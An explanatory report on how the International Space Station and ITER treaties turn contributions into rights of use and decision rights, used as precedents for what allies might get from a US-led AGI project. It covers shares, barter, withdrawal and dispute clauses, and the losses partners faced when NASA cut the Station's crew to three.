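# The International Space Station and ITER as models for allied shares in a US-led AGI project

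## What are these two partnerships, and why compare them with an AGI project?

The International Space Station is a research laboratory in low Earth orbit that the United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states built together. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor, still under construction in southern France, to which seven members contribute. In both projects, governments supply hardware, money or staff in return for rights set out in a treaty. That makes them useful precedents for asking what allies could get for helping if the United States led a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether they could count on keeping what they got. AGI means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

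### The Space Station

President Ronald Reagan launched the programme in his State of the Union address of 25 January 1984, when he directed NASA, the US space agency, to develop a permanently crewed station within a decade. In the excerpts in NASA's *President Reagan's Statement on the International Space Station*, he also invites other countries to take part and share the benefits. The United States had thus decided to build a station before it asked anyone to join. NASA first planned a grand station with three separate platforms in orbit, and it signed early agreements with Europe and Japan under which each would provide its own research module.

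The United States, Japan, Canada and nine European nations did not sign the full agreement until 29 September 1988, in Washington. Marco Ferrazzani and André Farand of the European Space Agency (ESA), who witnessed the negotiations, write in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* (2014) that the United States began with a separate draft for each partner. It accepted a single multilateral text only at the end of 1987, because the others found the bilateral method impractical. The United States was also ready to assert its jurisdiction over the whole Station, but after months of discussion the governments agreed that each partner would keep jurisdiction over the modules and people it provided.

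In 1993, after another redesign of the Station, the new Clinton administration proposed including Russia. The partners formally invited Russia on 6 December 1993 and it accepted eleven days later, according to the preamble of the treaty that followed, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces. The 1988 agreement had no clause for admitting new states, so the governments had to renegotiate it. They meant to change as little as possible, but by December 1996, after fifteen rounds of talks, they had changed so much that they replaced the text altogether. Fifteen governments signed the new Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA) on 29 January 1998.

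The 1988 agreement only ever took effect between the United States and Japan, and the 1998 agreement did not take effect for Europe until early 2007. Ferrazzani and Farand point out that in the meantime Europe did almost all its work on the Station under a one-page arrangement, in which most of the signatories promised to apply the 1998 agreement as far as their domestic law allowed. An ally in a project of this kind may have to start building long before its legal rights are complete.

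The station's price rose as the plans changed. Reagan and NASA had promised a station for no more than $8 billion, according to Time's *President Reagan addresses a crowd gathered to celebrate a successful mission*. By the signing in 1988, the figure was $23 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station*. ESA's *How much does it cost?* gives €100 billion for development, assembly and ten years of operation, of which Europe's share is around €8 billion. That estimate is old, and crews have lived aboard continuously since November 2000, so the total must now be higher.

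NASA and its partners plan to retire the Station at the end of 2030 and bring it down early in 2031 with a vehicle that NASA has ordered from SpaceX, according to Adnkronos's *Accordo tra ESA e Vast per il futuro delle stazioni spaziali commerciali* (2026). The date could still change. A US Senate committee has approved a bill that would keep the Station flying until 2032, but both houses and the president would have to agree, as Tribou noted in *Congress’ updated NASA directive seeks to extend space station life to 2032* (2026). NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, agreed in July 2026 on operation until 2030, and Russia has since been discussing 2032 with its partners, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *International Space Station operations may be extended until 2032*. The Russian news report *МКС могут использовать и после 2030 года* (2026) quotes a NASA spokesman as saying in November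 that the agency was still aiming for 2030 but saw no technical obstacle to flying longer. The date matters to the partners because a fixed share of the Station has value only while they can use it.

### ITER

ITER's purpose is to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can work as a source of energy. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. They already had a complete engineering design from earlier joint work under the International Atomic Energy Agency when they concluded the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). The agreement puts the headquarters at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, near Aix-en-Provence, and makes Euratom the "Host Party" and France the "Host State".

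The machine is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel chamber in which magnets hold an extremely hot gas, or plasma, away from the walls. South Korea made four of the chamber's nine sectors and Europe made five, according to 24 Канал's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Workers fit each sector with thermal shielding and two magnet coils before lowering it into the pit. The last sector to arrive came from Europe, as World Nuclear News reported on 5 October in *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Assembly has lately run ahead of schedule. The sixth sector module went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the seventh followed on 25 and 26 November. The remaining two should be in place by the middle of 2027, based on the dates in Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules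 in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

ITER is recovering from a long delay. Tests at the end of 2021 revealed leaks in the thermal shield, and engineers traced them to corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of piping and had to lift one module back out of the pit for repair. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion. The project's total cost is harder to state because members contribute components as well as cash, and each buys its components through its own domestic agency. Under the 2024 schedule, ITER will begin operating with hydrogen and deuterium in 2034, and in 2039 with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture that matters for a power plant. A member that joined in 2006 will therefore have waited more than three decades for the main experiment.

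### What partners give and what they get

A holiday cottage built jointly by several families illustrates two terms used in this report. If a family of roofers puts on the roof instead of paying money, that is an **in-kind contribution**. South Korea's vessel sectors for ITER are also in-kind contributions. If one family later gives another its week in August in exchange for boiler repairs, without any money changing hands, that is **barter**. The space agencies barter routinely. ESA's *International Space Station legal framework* gives the example of a deal that traded use of Europe's Columbus laboratory for transport on the Space Shuttle.

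Each family also gets a fixed number of weeks a year in the cottage, to use as it likes within the house rules. The Station's equivalent is a **utilization share**, a fixed percentage of the usable capacity. ESA's share is 8.3% of resources such as communications and crew time. A **decision right** is like a family's vote on whether to knock down a wall or sell the cottage. A family can have weeks without a vote, but it loses them if the others decide to sell.

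The two projects distribute decision rights very differently. The Station has a lead state, the United States, and no organisation of its own. National and European space agencies carry out the IGA, each funding and running its own programme, and a memorandum of understanding (MOU) between NASA and each of the other partners fills in the details. Ferrazzani and Farand compare this to a wheel with NASA at the hub: the duties that the Canadian and Japanese agencies owe each other, for example, pass through their separate agreements with NASA. The partners aim for consensus in their joint management bodies, but the United States is in charge of overall management, engineering integration, safety requirements and operational planning. The two lawyers, who worked for one of the other partners, think this lets the United States impose specifications on its partners, along with the costs of meeting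 them. They otherwise praise the agreement and recommend it as a model.

In return, the partners hold property, so the United States leads the Station but does not own all of it. Under the IGA, each partner owns the modules it contributes, or names the entity that does, and keeps legal jurisdiction over them in orbit.

ITER has no lead state. It is an international organisation with legal personality, so it can sign contracts, hold property and go to court in its own name. All seven members sit on its Council, which must be unanimous on the most serious matters, such as the total budget or a change in how members divide the costs. A Director-General runs the project with a staff who may not take instructions from any government. The host must support the site, and the Council needs its agreement on public health, safety and licensing, but hosting gives it no right to manage the rest of the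 project. The United States has the last word on most things aboard the Station, but in ITER it is one of seven members. The two partnerships also share results differently, as ITER's members share its scientific and technological benefits equally for fusion research.

### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

Nothing like either structure exists for AGI. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable American AI systems and control the two things a partner would most want to share. One is the **model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The other is **inference compute**, the computing capacity used to run trained models rather than to train them. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, cites an estimate that frontier developers devote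 less than 40% of their computing power to inference, but doesn't name the source. If that is roughly right, a partner promised a tenth of the inference compute would get less than 4% of the total computing power.

The US government has become much more involved with these companies in the autumn of 2026, but it has announced no project of its own to build AGI, so there is none for an ally to hold a share in. At the end of September the leading developers agreed in an accord with President Donald Trump to admit outside evaluators to their laboratories. An executive order of 29 September adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI. Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity and standards for advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*,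 it will also consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches. The force advises and coordinates, and everyone on its published list of members and outside participants holds or has held office in the United States.

The nearest thing to a joint public effort is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. Townhall reports that the developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to it. The companies are lending capacity to government research, which is far from a government building AGI, and further still from building it with allies such as Japan or the Netherlands.

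A US-led AGI project with foreign partners is therefore only a proposal. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out one of the more developed versions. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international venture that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a few decisions. Forethought presents most of the series as work in progress and does not plan to continue this line of research, so the proposal is far from being a plan that a government has adopted.

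Forethought notes that earlier writers mostly looked to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Station and ITER are relevant to the narrower question of what a government gets for supplying a part that the project needs. US allies would likewise contribute chips, chipmaking machines, electricity, capital and skilled people to an AGI project.

The comparison is weakest on ownership. NASA could offer partners a share of the American modules because the United States owned them. Private firms own the leading AI models, so the US government would first have to buy, commandeer or otherwise obtain from them whatever it meant to promise allies. Allies would also have a weaker position than the station's partners. Europe still owns its Columbus module in orbit, but an ally that sold chips to an American data centre would give up ownership of them in return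 for payment and perhaps a promise.

That promise is hard to rely on because a partner has to spend first, often over many years, and the lead state may then be tempted to offer less than it agreed. Economists call this risk **hold-up**. Even without openly breaching the agreement, the lead state can redesign the project, delay it or end it early, leaving the partner with the same percentage of something worth much less. The partner's **recourse** is whatever it can then do about this under the agreement. Both projects have run long enough to provide evidence on whether an ally can buy a share that the lead state cannot later take back.

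## How does the Space Station turn contributions into rights of use?

In the Government of Canada's copy of the IGA, Article 1.3 grants rights to use the Station to a partner that provides "flight elements", meaning modules and other equipment in orbit. Article 9 divides these into user elements, chiefly laboratories, where research takes place, and infrastructure elements, which supply what a laboratory needs, such as electricity. A partner that provides a laboratory keeps the use of it, minus a fixed share for the partners whose infrastructure keeps it running.

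The MOUs set the percentages. Europe's are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* that NASA and ESA signed on the same day as the treaty.

### Dividing what is left after housekeeping

The partners first set aside the space, power and crew time they need to assemble the Station, maintain it and store its spare parts and supplies. They call this housekeeping, and their shares apply only to the remainder, which is available for research. During construction, a board chaired by NASA controlled the housekeeping allowance. In regular operation, a panel with one member from each agency identifies it in a yearly plan, which the panel adopts by consensus. The agencies promise to keep housekeeping small but set no ceiling on it.

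Russia keeps all the research space in its own segment and, apart from some agreed exchanges of electricity, all the resources that the segment produces. The other four partners divide the rest as follows.

| Partner | US laboratories | European laboratory | Japanese laboratory | Power and crew time | Common running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
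| Japan | – | – | 51% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Europe | – | 51% | – | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A partner therefore has separate rights to room for its experiments and to a share of the resources that experiments use. The share belongs to the partner rather than to its module, so Europe can use its crew time on an experiment in the American laboratory. At first, the agencies rationed only power and crew time, and partners could use cooling, data handling and spacewalks without a fixed allocation.

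Canada supplied the Station's large robotic arm, the movable base on which the arm travels and a smaller, more dexterous robot, but no laboratory. This equipment helps to assemble and maintain the Station, so most of it counts as infrastructure. In exchange, Canada receives the equivalent of 2.3% of the research space in the other three partners' laboratories.

NASA receives 46.7% of the European and Japanese laboratories partly in return for electricity from its solar panels. NASA and ESA agreed that the division should also take account of NASA's role in overall management, systems engineering and integration, but they put no separate figure on that role. Europe therefore cannot tell how much of its laboratory it gives up for electricity and how much for NASA's role. An ally in a US-led AGI project would have the same difficulty if the United States counted management as part of its contribution.

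The agencies also give no formula linking the percentages to the cost or size of what each partner built. Europe and Japan both keep 51% of their own laboratories, but Japan gets 12.8% of the power and crew time and Europe gets 8.3%. Japan's laboratory is more elaborate, with an outdoor platform for experiments and its own robotic arm, which may explain part of the difference. The shares are now fixed, so a partner whose module costs twice the original estimate doesn't get a larger share. The partners have also agreed not to recover their development costs from one another.

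### What Europe receives and what it owes

Suppose that the European laboratory, Columbus, holds ten racks (the standard cabinets for experiments) and that the crew has 35 hours a week left for the four partners' research after housekeeping. Both numbers are illustrative.

Europe keeps 5.1 of the ten racks, NASA gets 4.67 and Canada gets the equivalent of 0.23. Europe also receives 8.3% of the 35 hours a week, or about 2.9 hours. NASA receives 26.8 hours, Japan 4.5 and Canada 0.8.

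Europe's 51% is thus less generous than it looks. If the American and Japanese laboratories also held ten racks each, NASA would control about 19 racks and have 84 minutes of crew time a week per rack. Europe would have 34 minutes per rack. That might be enough for experiments that run by themselves, but if the experiments need an astronaut, Europe could have rack space it lacks the crew time to use.

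In return, Europe owes 8.3% of common system operations costs, which cover running the Station as a whole, including joint planning, the control centres and the launch of crew, food and other supplies. If the four partners' common costs came to $1 billion in a year, Europe would owe $83 million, in money or in services. Russia covers the costs that correspond to its own segment.

Europe must also pay for the upkeep of Columbus, including spare parts and engineering support on the ground, and for building and launching its experiments. The agreement entitles it to a proportionate share of the cargo space on flights to the Station, but it has to provide that space itself or buy it from another partner.

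The matching percentages seem fair, since a partner with twice the resources pays twice the common costs. But if housekeeping takes more crew time, each partner gets less research time for the same share of the costs. If repairs cut the crew's research time from 35 hours to 20, Europe's share would fall to about 1 hour and 40 minutes, while it would still owe 8.3% of common costs. The partners approve a cap on common costs, but they can revise it. If a partner fails to cover its share, NASA and ESA provide only for a meeting to decide what to do, which could include reducing that partner's allocation.

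Europe's rights and most of its duties began together, once Columbus was in orbit and working. This spared Europe from paying to run a Station it could not yet use, but did not compensate it for the wait. The agencies had planned to launch Columbus in October 2002. NASA launched it in February 2008, according to ESA's *The European built Node 3 module is ready to leave Turin* (2009). By then, crews had lived on the Station for more than seven years, during which Europe's standard share was zero. One cause of the launch delay was the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003, which, as Ferrazzani and Farand recall, imposed delays and extra costs on every partner for almost three years.

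### Seats for astronauts and approval of research

Crew time and crew seats are different rights. Crew time is the hours that astronauts of any nationality spend on a partner's research. A seat lets a partner send its own astronaut, who joins a single team with a common timetable and one commander. A European astronaut may therefore spend much of the day on maintenance or American experiments.

A partner's right to seats starts when it begins to share the common costs. While the Station had a crew of three, NASA and Russia each had half the seats, subject to adjustment as the other partners joined. For a crew of seven, Russia gets three seats and the other partners share four in the same percentages they use for resources. If each astronaut stays six months, eight astronauts can fill those four seats each year. Europe would then fly someone about every 18 months, Japan about once a year and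 Canada about once every five and a half years. The agencies balance the seats over time, so a partner can't insist on a place in a particular crew. NASA was to provide the living quarters and rescue vehicle that the larger crew needed.

ESA arranged flights for its astronauts before its own seats became available. In March 1997 it obtained two Shuttle flights and early use of some American research facilities in return for laboratory equipment. In May 2001 it signed a framework agreement with Russia's space agency for paid flights between 2001 and 2006. ESA describes both deals in its account of its barter agreements.

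Each year, every partner submits a plan for its research five years ahead. If the plan stays within the partner's allocation and does not conflict with another partner's plan, approval is automatic. This may be the most valuable procedural protection in the memorandum, since NASA manages the Station but can't reject a European experiment just because it would prefer a different one. An ally with a share of an AGI project's inference compute would want a similar rule, so that it could run its own work without asking the lead state to approve each use.

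The rule has exceptions. If a company or government from outside the partnership wants to use a module, all the partners must agree. The partner that provided a module also decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, the governments confirmed in letters exchanged when they signed the IGA that a partner could keep an experiment out of its laboratory if the experiment did not meet that partner's own interpretation of "peaceful purposes". Europe could therefore refuse a military experiment that NASA wanted to put in its own 46.7% of Columbus. Europe could not use this power to deny another partner electricity or crew time.

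When plans conflict, a panel of all the agencies tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it refers the conflict to a higher board, whose NASA chair may decide technical and programme questions if the members still disagree. The board can rearrange a schedule, but it can't change the rights that the memorandum specifically grants.

### Barter in practice

The partners may barter or sell any part of their allocations, on terms the two sides agree, and keep the revenue. A seller must still meet its own obligations. For example, Europe could sell some of its crew time to Japan but would remain responsible for 8.3% of the common costs unless the partners agreed otherwise.

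Partners also barter for things outside the allocation formula, especially launches. Europe and Japan had to compensate NASA for carrying their laboratories into orbit, but NASA agreed to provide the standard Shuttle launches for Canada's robotic equipment without compensation.

In October 1997, NASA agreed to launch ESA's Columbus laboratory and its first experiments. In return, ESA would supply Node 2 and Node 3, which connect other modules of the Station, along with freezers, spare parts and software support. NASA launched Columbus before ESA had delivered everything it promised, so the lead state also bore the risk that a partner might not deliver. The last item, Node 3, was not ready to leave Turin until 2009. Japan made a similar bargain for its laboratory, Kibo. *Japan's ISS Program Status*, a 2005 conference paper, describes how the Japanese space agency, JAXA, was building a centrifuge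 for NASA in exchange for Kibo's launch. NASA later cancelled the centrifuge module.

Barter attracted ESA because it kept public money in Europe. Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, who both worked for ESA, add in *No Exchange of Funds* (1999) that it fixed the price of launches years in advance, when ESA could not be sure what NASA would charge later. They put the additional work for European industry at more than €300 million, a figure that measures contracts, not savings. They acknowledge that a final balance would be possible only after the projects were complete.

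The terms of a deal could still change after its price was fixed. NASA asked ESA to redesign Nodes 2 and 3 to take over functions of the planned American living quarters. In an amendment signed in August 2000, NASA took responsibility for buying some of Node 3's American equipment. Because ESA no longer had to bear the risk of rising prices in the United States, it accepted a deal that was still financially unequal. NASA then ordered further changes. As its main compensation under a second amendment, in July 2002, ESA no longer had to build most of the refrigerator-freezers it had promised. Instead of nine for use in orbit, one flight spare and training units, it had to deliver a single test unit.

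ESA did somewhat better in a deal over the cupola, a module with windows. It was to build two cupolas, and in return NASA would launch five external experiments and some extra cargo. In September 1999, before the agencies had signed, NASA told ESA to drop the second cupola. NASA left its own commitments unchanged, so ESA owed it the difference, a debt NASA agreed to cancel as part of the 2002 settlement. ESA's own account, the source for all of this, shows that ESA could get something in return when NASA changed the specifications, although it did not always recover the full cost. The account doesn't show how NASA valued the exchanges. ESA also concedes that barter made it dependent on its partners' schedules.

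Partners can trade access as well as hardware. In 2001, Canada gave ESA a device that shields experiments from vibration, and in exchange received 5% of ESA's time on its Fluid Science Laboratory. But Canada had to supply the resources for its experiments, such as power, from its own 2.3% share. A partner that gets time on a machine may also need a larger share of the resources the machine uses.

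Ferrazzani and Farand report many letter agreements in which agencies cooperate on research or barter for each other's rights of use. This suggests that the partners consider their shares worth trading, but it doesn't show how much of its allocation each has used. To use its share, a partner also needs money for experiments and room on a cargo ship, which the share itself doesn't provide. Ferrazzani and Farand add that an agreement has the formal status of an "implementing arrangement" only if NASA is a party and the agreement carries out an existing duty in a memorandum. It's uncertain how far the Station's basic rules apply to other agreements, although this uncertainty has not caused insoluble problems.

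### Paying the running costs with cargo ships

The partners also try to avoid sending each other cash for common costs. If NASA agrees, a partner can offset its share by performing services for the Station. Europe chose to provide the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship that could also push the Station into a higher orbit. ESA's *International Space Station gets a boost from Europe* describes a plan for nine flights to cover Europe's 8.3% share over ten years. The number later fell, and SpaceNews reported that, until late 2010, the agreement with NASA called for five ships.

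Paying in kind was still expensive. In November 2008, European ministers considered a proposal to spend €1.376 billion on using the Station between 2009 and 2012, mainly on four ATV cargo ships. According to SpaceNews, the proposal caused the hardest debate of a meeting that also covered many new programmes. The obligation recurs for as long as the Station flies, so a government that joined to have a laboratory there has to keep persuading its finance ministry to pay for cargo ships.

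Japan flew its own cargo ship, the HTV, to the station nine times, beginning in 2009, and has continued with a successor, the HTV-X. JAXA describes these deliveries as Japan's share of the common costs. NASA likewise said, in a statement published by SpaceNews, that its limited cargo space on the Japanese and European vehicles was compensation for those costs, and that it had no plans to buy further deliveries from Japan.

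The partners' contributions have changed as their needs have changed. Europe moved from supplying cargo ships to supplying service modules for Orion, NASA's crew capsule for the Moon. In October 2025, ESA asked companies to propose a commercial cargo mission to the Station that would meet its obligations, but it cancelled the call in December. It has since announced a revised barter with NASA that uses a European cargo return programme instead, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments*. Japan and the United States have also raised the possibility of counting small return capsules towards Japan's share, according to terms of cooperation published by JAXA. The 8.3% and 12.8% shares set how much of the common costs each partner owes, but each partner has to keep negotiating with NASA over which contributions will count.

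### No automatic share in additions

The formula covers only the elements that the agreements list. Article 14 of the IGA encourages each partner to let the others take part in later additions "where appropriate", but gives them no rights in those additions. If the United States attached a new laboratory, Europe could not claim 8.3% of the laboratory's resources or any of its racks without negotiating a new agreement.

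The United States has more control over additions to the station than the other partners do. A partner that wants to add something must notify all the others and reach an agreement with the United States, which checks that the addition fits the overall programme. The partner also needs the agreement of any other partner whose module or spacecraft the addition would affect. An addition can't change a partner's rights in the original elements without that partner's consent.

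This gap would matter much more in an AGI project, because AI developers often replace their leading models within a year, whereas a laboratory module can remain useful for decades. If an ally's share covered only the models and data centres listed when it signed, the United States could honour the agreed percentages and still leave the ally with rights to an obsolete system.

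## What could partners do when the United States changed the Space Station?

Spacelab had given European governments a reason to want protection against NASA's changes of plan. They built this laboratory, which flew inside the Space Shuttle, under NASA's management in the 1970s and early 1980s. Ferrazzani and Farand recall that NASA could impose new requirements on ESA, which lost adequate control of its own costs and schedule. Some in the European space community later called working with the Americans on the Shuttle a "stupid" mistake because it had weakened Europe's ability to develop comparable technology, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Cold War Politics Shaped International Space Station*. Europe's negotiators therefore proposed that the Station be a "genuine partnership", and the phrase went into the treaty. It means that each partner keeps control of its own programme, but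 it gives the other partners no control over the American programme, which NASA, Congress and successive presidents changed many times.

### Who decides when the partners disagree

The memoranda set out what happens when the bodies that manage the Station can't reach consensus. For design and assembly, a control board chaired by NASA decided the Station's configuration and launch order. ESA could appeal the chair's decisions to a committee that NASA and ESA chaired jointly. For operation and research, the NASA chair of the Multilateral Coordination Board can break a deadlock.

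A partner that objects to a decision does not have to apply it to its own hardware while the agencies are still discussing it. If NASA ordered a change to Columbus, for example, ESA could leave the laboratory as it was until the appeal was over. While an appeal over design is under way, though, NASA may still carry out the decision on American hardware. A partner can therefore delay a change to its own module, but it can't stop the United States from cancelling an American module that the partner was counting on.

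The chair has no power over political questions. The memorandum between NASA and ESA allows only consultation on them, first between officials and then between the heads of the agencies. Any partner may also request talks between governments under Article 23 of the IGA, and the United States must include all the partners if the requesting partner thinks the matter concerns them all. A partner planning a major design change that may affect the others must notify them as early as it can, but it doesn't need their consent.

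If consultation fails, the partners concerned may turn to conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only in a form they agree on. The United States can therefore refuse to arbitrate. Canada and Europe seem to have wanted a firmer commitment between themselves, since they exchanged letters in 1988 confirming they were willing to submit disputes to arbitration. They did not repeat the exchange when they signed the new treaty ten years later.

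### Paying, claiming and leaving

Article 15 makes each partner's financial obligations subject to "the availability of appropriated funds". Each government promises only its best efforts to obtain the money, and must notify and consult the others if it runs short. If Congress declines to fund a module, the United States probably would not break the treaty by failing to deliver it.

The other partners have the same way out. When France signed in 1998, it declared that it would not finance the Station beyond its original commitment. The European states, with some American involvement, spent a year debating whether this counted as a formal reservation to the treaty. They took no action, and in 1999 France subscribed to less of the variable cost of using the Station. Ferrazzani and Farand note that only ESA was affected.

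A partner would also find it hard to claim damages. Under Article 16, the partners waive claims against one another for damage arising from Station and launch activities, including loss of revenue and loss of use of property. The waiver has exceptions, such as wilful misconduct, but it would probably bar a claim for the cost of delay after a launch accident.

Any partner may withdraw on one year's written notice. The partners must try to agree on the terms of the withdrawal before the year is up. The treaty sets no penalty for leaving and does not entitle a partner to a refund of what it has spent.

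Canada is the only partner with a special rule for withdrawal. Its robotic arm was essential for assembling the Station, so if Canada left, it would have to ensure that the United States could keep using Canadian equipment. It would also have to hand over any drawings, software, spare parts, tools and test equipment that the United States requested. The two governments would then negotiate a withdrawal agreement. If that agreement transferred the robots to the United States, Canada would receive "adequate compensation", which the treaty doesn't define.

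This clause prevents a small partner from using an irreplaceable part as leverage against the United States. The partners have no equivalent protection, because the United States could withdraw without any duty to keep supplying the electricity that the European and Japanese laboratories run on. An ally that supplied something essential to an AGI project should expect the United States to ask for a clause like Canada's. The ally would have good reason to ask for the same promise in return, so that it could still run the models if the United States left or closed the project.

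### The redesigns and the invitation to Russia

Europe, Japan and Canada joined in 1988 and agreed to supply hardware worth $8 billion at their own expense, according to *Space Stations*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Smith 2002). The Station was supposed to operate for 30 years. Within a year, a budget cut led NASA to postpone the first launch, which also delayed the partners' modules. The partners were unhappy that NASA had not consulted them.

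Congress prompted the next redesign in the autumn of 1990, when it cut the Station's annual budget from $2.5 billion to $1.9 billion and its appropriations committees told NASA to plan for about $15.6 billion through 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The smaller design had less room for science. The White House science office and a committee of the National Research Council both concluded that materials research could not justify building it. They also criticised NASA for having no firm plans to fly a centrifuge, which they considered essential for life sciences research, and NASA then agreed to launch one.

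By 1993 Congress had provided $11.4 billion for the Station. NASA had spent most of it on designs and redesigns and had launched nothing. When NASA revealed that costs had grown by another $1 billion, President Bill Clinton gave it 90 days to find a cheaper design. Veggeberg's *President To Space Station* reported at the time that NASA officials expected Congress to cancel the project unless the new version halved the cost of development and deployment. The redesign also cut the planned operating life from 30 years to 10, so the partners lost two-thirds of the years in which they could use their shares.

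The White House announced a preliminary agreement with Russia on a joint station on 2 September 1993, three months before the other partners formally invited Russia to join, though they had been helping to draft the invitation since the spring. The United States had its own reasons for wanting Russia to join, above all to stop it from exporting missile technology. Russia claimed it would lose $400 million by restructuring a contract to supply rocket technology to India, and the United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million for cooperation on the Station. By 1998 the United States had paid Russia about $800 million, although the original partners had agreed to minimise payments among themselves.

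The original partners got a better station out of this, at least on paper. The joint version had a quarter more usable volume than the American design it replaced, 42.5 kilowatts more power and room for a crew of six instead of four. The partners also got a say in the new treaty, although only the United States and Japan had the legal right to amend the old one.

They also became dependent on Russia. Congress had said that Russian participation "should enhance and not enable" the Station, yet the Station needed Russian living quarters and lifeboats, and Russian cargo ships to keep it in orbit. The living quarters, a module called Zvezda, arrived more than two years late. American officials had promised that Russian participation would save $2 billion, but in 1998 a senior NASA official conceded that it had added $1 billion to the cost.

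Partners also changed their own plans in these years. Canada's new prime minister decided in February 1994 to end his country's role, then agreed to a revised one. ESA cancelled some planned hardware when money was short. The flexible funding rules that exposed partners to Congress's budget decisions also let them cut back without a penalty.

### The crew of three

The most serious quarrel began in 2001, when NASA revealed that it needed an extra $4 billion to finish the Station, which soon rose to $4.8 billion. The year before, Congress had capped development spending at $25 billion by law. George W. Bush's new administration supported the cap and cut hardware to stay within it. It cancelled an American propulsion module and indefinitely deferred the living quarters, the crew rescue vehicle and Europe's Node 3.

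NASA had promised some of this. Under its memorandum with ESA, NASA "will" provide a habitation module for four people and a rescue vehicle for at least four. Ferrazzani and Farand explain that the negotiators used "will" in the memoranda to express an obligation, as they used "shall" in the treaty. But the ESA memorandum also makes each agency's ability to carry out its obligations subject to the availability of funds.

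The rescue vehicle mattered because the Station can house only as many people as its lifeboats can bring home. A single Russian Soyuz capsule holds three, and Smith reports that operating and maintaining the Station took the time of two and a half people, which left half of one person's time for research. Flight International reported that Europe would get 100 minutes of research a week and Canada 30.

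Those figures follow from the partners' shares. If an astronaut works 40 hours a week, half of one person's time is 20 hours. Europe's 8.3% of that is about 100 minutes, and Canada's 2.3% is about 28. With a crew of seven and the same amount of maintenance, Europe would have had about 15 hours, so it would have lost almost nine-tenths of its research time while its percentage stayed the same. An ally promised a tenth of an AGI project's inference compute could suffer the same loss if the United States built a smaller data centre or reserved more of it for its own security work before dividing up the rest.

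The partners were unlikely to get their money back. By June 2002, Europe, Canada and Japan had spent about $8.2 billion of the $11 billion they planned to invest. Without a larger crew, their astronauts would also have had no regular places on the station and could have made only short visits.

Flight International reported that all three called the situation "unacceptable" and accused NASA of breaking its word, that ESA was threatening to leave, and that Japan planned to renegotiate its commitment. ESA's ministers responded most strongly when they met in Edinburgh on 14 and 15 November 2001. ESA's *The Edinburgh Ministerial Council* (2001) records that they approved €847 million for using the Station between 2002 and 2006. But they blocked about 60% of the money, roughly €500 million, until 2003, according to Furniss, a journalist at Flight International. SpaceDaily reported that they would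 release it when NASA confirmed that it was standing by its "original agreement".

Europe's legal position was weak. ESA was still relying on the one-page provisional arrangement, and its memorandum with NASA did not take effect until January 2008, days before the launch of Columbus. Article 15 would have been an obstacle even with the treaty fully in force. But ESA, like the United States, was free to withhold money, and its ministers could do so without permission from a court or a board.

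NASA could not easily give the partners the assurance they wanted, because it did not have reliable figures for its own costs. In November 2001, a task force under Tom Young, a retired Lockheed Martin executive, concluded that NASA's estimate of $8.3 billion for the remaining work was not credible. It suggested that NASA spend two years restoring its credibility, after which the United States could reconsider the rescue vehicle and living quarters, or perhaps barter with a partner for something similar. In April 2002, Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, could not check whether NASA was within the legal limit, because NASA could not provide the data.

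With a second Soyuz docked, the Station could house six people without an American rescue vehicle. But a 2000 law meant to stop the spread of weapons to Iran normally barred NASA from paying Russia for Station work unless the president certified that Russia's space agency had made no forbidden transfers. The law had an exception for threats to the crew's safety, but members of Congress sharply criticised NASA's interpretation of it. Talks about developing a rescue vehicle with Europe or Japan had also reportedly stopped because NASA's budget was so uncertain.

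In June 2002 the heads of the agencies reaffirmed their commitment to the Station but did not settle the size of the crew. ESA's Director General, Antonio Rodotà, insisted that the Station needed a crew of six or seven for NASA to meet its international agreements. According to FlightGlobal, the partners expected little from their next meeting, in December, and Japan had already delayed its laboratory to 2007.

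ESA was the first to give way, at least in part, when its ministers released some of the blocked money in May 2003, mainly for the ATV cargo ship and ground facilities. ESA's *Securing Europe's access to space, now and for the future* (2003) describes the earlier block as a sign that Europe was willing to cooperate, "but not at any price". It also explains that the ATV would help make up for the smaller Shuttle fleet after the loss of Columbia that February. The accident made the ATV more valuable to NASA, but also made it harder for Europe to withhold the ship without harming the Station, which Europe's own laboratory needed.

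The Station got its larger crew in 2009, when two docked Soyuz capsules allowed six people to live aboard. Node 3 arrived in 2010, but NASA never delivered the habitation module or the rescue vehicle. Europe's regular share of crew time began only in 2008, so its share came from a crew of three for little more than a year. Without the launch delays, Europe would have lost much more crew time to the cut.

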